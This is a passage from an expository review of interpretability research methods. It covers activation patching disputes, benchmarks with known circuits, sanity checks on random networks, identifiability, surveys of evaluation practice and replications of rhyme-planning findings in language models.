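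The two groups agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also got about 4% for the MLP block, and about 70% for the residual stream. Both groups therefore think the information about name order is in the residual stream. On the measure that Wu and colleagues prefer, the MLP direction would not have misled anyone. But many papers report logit differences, and a paper that reported only the 46.7% would have located the information in the wrong place. Patching the whole component for comparison, as Makelov and colleagues did, would have shown that something was wrong.

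### Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

All these disputes would be easier to settle with a network whose mechanism we already knew, and researchers have built some. Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The two artificial circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests came from Tracr. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) provides small "semi-synthetic" models that carry out a specified circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) standardizes how researchers compare methods for locating circuits and the variables a model uses.

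Trying a test on a network whose mechanism is known can expose a bad test. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions of it. Under zero ablation, faithfulness scored the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 percentage points of agreement with the model. Because the correct circuit was known, an error in the reference circuit can't explain this result.

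Even when the program is known, it may be unclear which edges belong in the circuit. One Tracr model computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The edge seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but unnecessary under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. An earlier study tested three search algorithms that used resampling against an answer key based on zero ablation, and none fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues based the key on resampling too and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three got perfect scores.

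The main objection to these benchmarks is that a mechanism planted by researchers may be much tidier than one a model learns from ordinary text. The IOI circuit, for example, has backup heads and heads that work against the right answer, which a programmer would have no reason to include. A method that succeeds on a planted circuit may therefore still fail on a real model, although failing on a planted circuit does show a serious problem with the method.

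The available evidence fits this worry. In the experiments with search algorithms and resampled activations, faithfulness misranked 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the pretrained language models. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that InterpBench lacks the full complexity of learned mechanisms. The two sets of models also differ in their tasks and in the circuits found, so planting may not fully explain the gap. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still include evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

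## Why do methods find explanations where there is nothing to explain?

An untrained network is another case where researchers know something about the right answer in advance. Its weights are random numbers, so it contains no learned mechanism, and a method that reports one has failed. Several widely used methods give much the same results on untrained networks as on trained ones.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

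A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn over an image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several saliency methods by randomizing what the network had learned.

In the first test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they redrew the map and compared it with the original.

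In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorizing, and this one did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They argued that if randomly reassigning the diagnoses of CT scans doesn't change an explanation, the explanation can't be about how scans relate to diagnoses.

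| Method | Map after randomizing weights | Map after randomizing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Outline of the object remains, but signs change | Outline remains, but signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Still highlights most of the object |

Gradient × input can produce a map that traces a handwritten digit even if the gradients are meaningless. It multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient at that pixel, so a pixel with the value 0 scores 0 whatever the weights are. The empty background of the picture has the value 0, so only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

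Visual inspection and statistical measures sometimes gave different results on whether a map had changed. With integrated gradients, a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers. The old and new maps also still correlated when the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as having fully passed.

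Passing the weight test isn't strong evidence in a method's favor. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program that turned the network's weights into colored noise would pass, since different weights would give different noise. Plain gradients also passed, but they did worse than a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' test, which involves deleting pixels and retraining.

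*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of tasks confounded the original sanity-check experiments, so some of the apparent failures came from the images rather than the methods. If an image contains only a digit, two very different networks can both respond only to the digit, and accurate maps of both may look alike.

Even an untrained network computes something that a method can describe. Adebayo and colleagues showed that gradient maps of a very simple image network mostly pick out edges because of the network's architecture. An edge map may therefore be a fair description of an untrained network without being evidence of what a trained one has learned.

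### Readable features in random language models

Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue. They often produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers have a language model label them. The model reads passages that activate a feature, writes a description, and then uses that description to predict where else the feature is active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high "auto-interpretability" score.

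Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated these scores for Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones
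- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them. In the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and randomized versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the problem was worse in larger models.

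One feature in an untrained model was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Such features probably arise because a random network turns the same token into similar activations each time, even though it hasn't learned what the word means. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. The control lacked this consistency because its tokens had no fixed embedding.

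Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Some features of the trained model were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

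So the trained and random models did differ, but the usual score didn't reflect the difference. The paper's title has changed accordingly. Other researchers cite an earlier version as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but the current title is about the metrics. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They tested one family of models and used one model as the labeler. In earlier work on chess, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

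Randomizing the autoencoder instead of the language model reveals a similar problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that kept an autoencoder's feature directions close to their random starting values. This autoencoder scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common evaluations. A paper that reports a high score therefore also needs to report the scores for a random model and a random autoencoder.

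### Matching an algorithm to a network that can't do the task

Testing what a feature causes seems to avoid this problem, because a random feature shouldn't control behavior in a meaningful way. In causal abstraction, a popular form of this test, the researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables, and checks whether changing a stored value has the same effect as it would in the algorithm.

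Another example from the indirect object task is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second of the two names. Here it begins with the second, so the algorithm answers "Juana". If we replace the variable with its value from an example with the other order, the algorithm answers "Kristi". The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks its answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

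Because the variable may be spread over many neurons, the researcher trains an "alignment map" to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, then swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that a perfect match exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the task, under four further assumptions:

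1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, if every input produces a unique pattern of activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from that pattern and set new activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

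Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a small reversible neural network as the map. On the indirect object task, the match was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. A linear map matched almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

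These results don't show that every published match is meaningless. The theorem proves that a map exists, not that anyone can find it from limited data. In a separate task about whether pairs of numbers are equal, accuracy for one of the three proposed algorithms never got much above 50%, even with the flexible map. Sutter and colleagues' map for language models also had low accuracy on names it hadn't seen in training. Testing on new names is easy and would have revealed the overfitting.

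Keeping the map linear also helps, but only if models store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies of several networks that suggest some information is stored non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. The restriction therefore looks reasonable for now, although researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find a counterexample.

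Linear maps can also produce false explanations. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them find "parasite" features, which link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. The risk grows with more flexible maps. In one grammar experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural.

### The dead salmon

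*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by some of the researchers who study identifiability, tries to explain these failures with a single diagnosis. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity was significantly related to the emotional situations.

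The mistake was failing to correct for multiple comparisons. A brain scan measures thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. The same thing can happen with a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a connection with deception and counts a result as significant if it would occur by chance only 1% of the time. If none of the features is related to deception, about 100 will still pass.

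Now suppose 50 of the features are related to deception and the test detects 80% of them. The researcher finds 40 real deception features and about 100 false ones (1% of the other 9,950), so roughly 70% of the "deception features" are false. Reading the best examples won't necessarily help, since a person who expects deception may see it in many passages.

There are two standard remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.01 / 10,000, or one in a million. This reduces the expected number of false discoveries to about 0.01, but the test will also miss more of the real features. The other remedy is to use new data to retest only the features that passed. About one of the 100 false discoveries will pass again, along with about 32 of the 40 real ones.

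Neither remedy would have helped Heap and colleagues, because a random network's "papers" feature really does respond to "papers". The pattern isn't due to chance, but it isn't something the model learned either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing a result with the results from random networks. The researcher calculates a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and repeats the whole analysis on B random versions:

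p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if the trained network beats them all.

The researchers tried this on BERT. They trained probes to predict whether a movie review was positive, using 1,000 sentences, and compared the trained model with 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random networks.

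BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Even a random network passes along information about which words were in the review, and words like "awful" often reveal the sentiment. The test shows only that these probes' accuracy isn't evidence that BERT learned anything beyond this word information.

The trained model did better in a third experiment, which repeated, on a small Pythia model, a test of whether places' latitude and longitude can be predicted from activations for their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and still accounted for 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the final layers their advantage over random layers was clearly significant. So the trained layers added geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

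A comparison with a random network tests different things depending on which parts are randomized. The geography experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomized the later layers, which tests what training adds in those layers. Randomizing everything would test what training as a whole adds. If a paper reports only "better than random", readers can't tell which comparison was made.

### Explanations as estimates

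*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation like an estimate in statistics, with stated assumptions and a stated uncertainty. Before looking for one, researchers should choose the questions it has to answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error, D. The error of an explanation e is then:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) over all questions q

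In the invented bank example, the income rule's error would be much larger if the questions included what happens when somebody changes the postcode.

On this view, a result may depend on the particular data or random seed, or even the best explanation of the chosen kind may fit badly. The measurement may not match the claim, as when a probe finds information in a network and the paper claims that the network uses it. Several incompatible explanations may also fit equally well, which is the problem of identifiability. The researchers consider this last problem the deepest, because neither more data of the same kind nor a better significance test can solve it.

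They acknowledge that authors could still choose questions that favor a preferred explanation, but reply that readers could at least see the choice. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. That exemption seems necessary, since much interpretability research starts when somebody notices something odd, but it lets authors call a weakly tested claim exploratory. The proposal has since contributed to the debate about standards for causal claims.

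### How many explanations fit one network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how bad the identifiability problem can get, using networks small enough for a computer to check large numbers of possible explanations.

Their first network calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including:

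XOR = (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

XOR = (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both give the right answer for every input. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the algorithm the network uses and the neurons that carry out each step.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether what remained still calculated XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each one, they looked for logical operations that matched the activations of its neurons, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

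One neuron can have several interpretations because its activations can take many values, while the algorithm's variables are only 0 or 1. We have to choose a threshold above which an activation counts as 1, and nothing about the neuron determines which threshold is right. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron calculates OR if we set the threshold at 0.3, and AND if we set it at 0.7.

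The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting with two XOR algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables when their values were swapped between inputs, as in the IIA test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The causal test left far fewer explanations than the circuit search, but it considered only two algorithms and did not settle which one the network used.

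Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline leveled off after four operations.

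Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, so many of the 45,543 explanations may be very similar. Their circuit search also tested only whether a circuit reproduced the output. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which ablates the same parts in the circuit and in the full model, would probably eliminate many of these circuits. On the other hand, the search skipped interpretations in which several neurons together represent one variable, which could make the counts too low.

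It's unclear how far the problem extends to language models. The largest network Méloux and colleagues tried distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers had at most three neurons each, and the earlier layers were too big to search. A model trained on many tasks may allow fewer alternative circuits, although the backup heads in GPT-2 show that language models can have redundant mechanisms too.

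Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because there may be more than one. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does B alone. These are the two smallest circuits, and because A and B are interchangeable, they are equally simple by any general measure.

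A further experiment can distinguish the candidate circuits. If we set neuron A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit that contains only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit that contains only A, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons. The researchers knew which neurons to change here, but in a large model, finding the experiment that separates the candidates may be the hardest part.

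Some people may accept several explanations, as long as each one lets them predict and control the model's behavior. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. It works well until two explanations give different predictions for an untested case, like the southern applicant who moves north.

### Two accounts of the same kind of network

This happened in published research on networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two operations, a and b, and has to output the single operation, ab, equivalent to doing b and then a.

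*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) argued that the networks represent each operation a as a matrix ρ(a), where multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with every possible answer c. The score is highest when c = ab.

The simplest case is adding numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The matrices are then rotations, and the score for an answer c is proportional to:

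cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

This is 1 when c is correct. The number k is a frequency, and one of the networks used the frequencies 16, 30 and 56. With k = 16 alone, an answer that is wrong by seven hours scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. If the three frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 3 in total and that wrong answer scores about 0.65. Another network trained on the same task used the same algorithm with four different frequencies.

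The matrices explained 95% to 98% of the variation in the output scores for clock addition, but less for some other groups, including 59% in one network that reordered five objects. Yet when the researchers removed the matrix components from that network's output, its error rose from almost zero to 20.86, and when they kept only those components, the error fell below its original value. Researchers would normally count these ablation results as strong support for the explanation.

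*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine reorderings of five or six objects and came to a different conclusion. It argued that the networks sort the reorderings into sets called cosets. For example, the 120 reorderings of five objects fall into five sets of 24, according to where the fifth object ends up. If b moves the fifth object to position 2, and a moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4, then ab (b followed by a) moves the fifth object to position 4. This rules out all but 24 answers, and the network can combine many such constraints until one answer remains.

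The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they overlap mathematically. We can write a reordering of five objects as a five-by-five matrix in which each column shows where one object goes, so knowing where the fifth object goes is the same as knowing the fifth column. A network that works with cosets will therefore contain the patterns that someone looking for matrices would expect, and removing those patterns will ruin its answers. So the ablation result for the matrix account doesn't rule out the coset account.

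Both papers had passed peer review. They are the two conflicting papers that Lan and colleagues cite in their case for auditing.

The third paper, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025), reconciled the two accounts. It describes networks whose neurons correspond to a finite collection of vectors. Multiplying these vectors by the matrix for any group operation only rearranges them. The matrices come from the first account, and the way they rearrange the vectors corresponds to the cosets of the second. The paper also finds that changing either input by a group operation changes the output scores predictably, a symmetry the earlier accounts had missed.

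Wu, Jaburi and colleagues checked their account by turning it into a mathematical proof about each network's accuracy. The obvious way to establish the accuracy is to run the network on every pair of inputs, of which there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 for five objects. A correct explanation should offer a shortcut. If the network closely follows a simple algorithm, one can prove that the algorithm gets the right answers, calculate how far the network can deviate from it, and conclude that the network is right wherever the deviation is too small to change the answer.

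This procedure was about three times faster than running every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained on reordering five objects. Neither of the earlier explanations alone gave a useful guarantee. A vague or wrong description of the weights would be unlikely to produce such a guarantee, so this is a much harder test than reproducing the output on a sample of inputs.

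For the other 55% of the networks, the proof gave a weaker guarantee or none. The explanation may not apply to them, or it may apply but the proof's estimate of the deviation is too cautious. Even where the proof succeeded, a different explanation might also have produced one. These networks had a single hidden layer and performed a task that mathematicians understand completely, so nobody yet knows whether such a proof is possible for a behavior of a large language model.

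## How well do published papers hold up?

The conflict over how networks learn group operations became apparent because several teams studied the same kind of network. Few published explanations get that much attention, so researchers have also surveyed large numbers of papers to see what evidence the papers present. Such surveys can show how often authors tested their explanations in ways that might have revealed they were wrong, but not whether the explanations are right.

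### How often do authors test their explanations?

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers on explainable AI from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. 58% included some form of quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the method on people. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 16 of the 312 papers.

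The share of papers with quantitative evaluations rose slightly over the period and the share with only anecdotes fell, while user studies stayed at around 20%. But quantitative evaluations do not necessarily test faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties that an explanation can have, including correctness (their term for faithfulness), compactness, and coherence with what people already believe. In 73 papers, researchers measured only one of these properties, often coherence, which is close to plausibility.

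The sample supports these conclusions well for the conferences it covers. Papers at other venues may be worse, since these conferences are selective. The survey also ends before most mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to conferences.

For a later survey, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers in the Scopus database whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. They then searched the same titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", which left 253 papers. Three people scored each of these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included a test with people.

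The 0.7% is a lower limit, because Suh and colleagues did not open the other 18,001 papers. Their search terms also left out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, so a paper whose abstract said only "we ran a user study with 40 doctors" would have counted as having no human test. They respond that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' figure is about thirty times higher than 0.7%, but they counted only papers that introduced a method, and the 18,254 probably include many that just use one.

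After excluding 16 off-topic papers, Suh and colleagues had 237 that mentioned some kind of human testing or feedback in the title or abstract. Of these, 109 (46%) included no test of the explanations on people. The tests in the other papers were often weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many evaluations just asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

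Some of the 18,254 papers may not have needed a test on people, because they made claims about faithfulness rather than usefulness.

### Causal claims without stated assumptions

The surveys by Nauta and colleagues and by Suh and colleagues contain little about circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) looks specifically at mechanistic papers. An identification assumption must be true for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. For example, a successful patch shows where a model stores a fact only if the patch didn't switch on a dormant pathway.

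One person audited ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of mechanistic research. None had a section stating its identification assumptions. The papers commonly reported a good score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without explaining what would make the score sufficient.

Two people then coded 30 papers and again found none with a dedicated section on assumptions. Lin and Liu counted 19 papers that substituted a score for an argument about causes when they resolved disagreements between the coders by a strict rule, and 26 when they used a permissive one. Under the strict rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that activation patching did better because researchers in that area had already published so much about its failures.

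The larger audit, of 30 papers, is weaker than it looks. The coders read only abstracts and a label for the type of method, and an abstract wouldn't normally show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. Finding no such section in any of the 30 papers therefore adds almost nothing to the audit of ten. The coding of substitution was also unreliable. When another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the strict codes was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu accept that the exact counts depend on the coding rules.

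Authors may address a problem even if their paper has no section on it. Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect objects has no list of identification assumptions, but it tests whether its circuit is complete and reports that it isn't. Lin and Liu criticize that paper for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, which is unfair because Makelov and colleagues published a year later.

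Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their checklists for authors:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
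5. Discuss what would be left of the conclusion if the main assumptions failed.

Authors might paste in the same paragraph every time, so Lin and Liu tell reviewers how to distinguish a real assumption from boilerplate. They also consider the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need causal theory, and reply that authors who believe this can avoid causal language. That seems fair, although it would make many papers much less exciting.

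### One method and a few good pictures

The problems caused by weak evidence are easier to see in genomics, where biologists sometimes know the right answer. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) combined a survey with an experiment.

One survey covered 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 on interpretable machine learning in genomics, using a Gemini model to extract information from them. Of these papers, 86% used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on somebody looking at the output and judging whether it made sense, and only 2.81% reported laboratory experiments to check it. Most described between one and three successes and didn't say how many other cases the researchers had examined.

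One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time, so the extraction was probably good. The sample is more questionable because the search accepted any genomics paper whose abstract mentioned an "attention mechanism", a standard component of many networks. Some of the 3,575 papers may have used attention to improve predictions without making a serious claim about interpretability.

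Zhou and colleagues applied five attribution methods to three models that predict whether proteins called transcription factors bind to a stretch of DNA. They compared the highest-scoring stretch with the known binding site and rated the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

On one of the models, the results depended mostly on the protein. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive binding site, every method had a median overlap above 0.5. For GATA1 and MAX, the medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, even though the researchers had chosen MAX as an easy case. For SP1 and TBP, most scores were close to zero. Agreement between methods was also weak. Across all models and proteins, the average correlation between two methods' rankings was never above 0.4.

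These results show why a few examples are weak evidence that a method works reliably. If a method finds the binding site in only 5% of 1,000 sequences, its authors still have 50 good pictures to choose from, and a reader who sees three of them can't tell the method from one that works 95% of the time.

But a poor match with biology can also come from the model rather than the attribution method. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model could make good predictions from the overall mix of letters. A faithful explanation of that model would not highlight the binding site. Zhou and colleagues chose these two proteins to test for this shortcut. The low scores show that biologists shouldn't read the highlighted regions as binding sites, but they don't show whether the model or the attribution method is responsible.

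At a minimum, Zhou and colleagues would require authors to use at least three methods of different kinds, compare them with random scores, and report results for all test cases. If the methods strongly disagree or do no better than chance, they advise researchers to stop there. They recommend choosing cases for laboratory checks at random and registering them in advance, because biologists who test only the most promising explanations won't learn how often the others fail.

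### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

Replication is a more direct check than a survey. A good recent example concerns Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reported that the model plans rhymes ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and injecting one for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

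In September 2026, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same kind of intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. By Jacopin's estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger. The features came from public cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to imitate a model's MLP blocks. Jacopin separated the original result into three claims:

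| Claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku | Result on the small open models |
|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | Reproduced |
| That position is the line break before the rhyming line | Not reproduced: it was almost always the last token before the rhyme |
| Features for the planned word are active at the line break | Not found |

Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and the injected word became likely enough to change what the model wrote in only two of them (with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85). Random features also tended to have their largest effect at the last token, though a much smaller one, so a sharp peak at one position may only show where interventions have the most effect. This doesn't explain Anthropic's peak, which came several words before the rhyme.

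A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also intervened at the line break and had the models write the whole last line. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word, "around", became the first word 703 times, but the intervention had no effect on the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

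Jacopin's preregistered measure nearly hid this. It counted lines that ended in the injected word's rhyme group, including some that just repeated the injected word, "around". That count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, which looks like weak evidence of planning, but among lines that didn't contain "around", it fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin devised this recount after seeing the data and labels it exploratory.

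All these tests could have failed because the transcoders missed the relevant features. Jacopin ran another test without a transcoder, using pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, so the fourth line needed a different rhyme. Copying all the activations at the line break from one poem to the other produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. This difference could easily be chance, and the test could have detected a change in about 1.4% of lines.

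This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B, the only model that rhymed well enough for the test, doesn't store a plan for the rhyme at the line break. It doesn't rule out a plan stored somewhere else. The patch left the third line's last word in place, so the model could still attend to it.

### What a failure on smaller models can show

Jacopin's results are not direct evidence about Claude. Small models may not plan rhymes even if large ones do, and the models in this experiment were poor at rhyming. On the poems in the patching test, Gemma rhymed in only 20% to 42% of lines. Jacopin also had to find features differently. Anthropic's researchers traced backwards from a finished line to the features that had influenced it, whereas Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. That search is more likely to find features that act just before the model writes a word, and could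 miss a more abstract plan.

The failure does limit how far Anthropic's finding generalizes, since other language models may not plan their rhymes at the line break as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Finding out where planning begins requires tests on larger open models, and two papers from the same year report such tests.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one simple task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", so it had to choose "an" before writing "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Removing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom built the rest of the line toward it.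 Ameisen also worked on the original Anthropic study, so this isn't a fully independent check, though the results don't particularly favor that study.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhyme sounds, and added it at a single position near the end of a poem's first line. The models then often switched to the new rhyme and changed the words before it. When steered towards rhymes with "light", Gemma 2 9B replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that all language models with at least 1 billion parameters plan in this way.

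Their intervention worked consistently on the last word of the first line, which may partly explain why Jacopin found nothing at the line break. But altering that word's activations could also make the model misidentify the sound it has to match, without changing a plan. The changes earlier in the second line are better evidence of planning, because we wouldn't expect them from a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment.

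Jacopin also repeated a version of this steering experiment on three models. On Llama 3.2 3B, steering cut the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30%, as expected, but on Gemma 2 2B it raised the share by up to 20 percentage points. The same setting changed activations about ten times as much in Gemma as in Llama, but the effects still went in opposite directions after Jacopin accounted for this.

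The three papers partly disagree because they test different things. Hanna and Ameisen look for features that represent a particular word and affect the words before it. Maar and colleagues accept a direction that represents only a rhyme sound, and Jacopin tests whether one specific location does what it did in Claude. The claim that some open models prepare for a rhyme before they reach it seems reasonably well supported. The more detailed mechanism Anthropic described has not been found in any of them.

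### Replications that mostly succeeded

Some well-known results hold up when the model is public and the method is clearly described. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) introduced software for running mechanistic experiments and tried it on two published studies.

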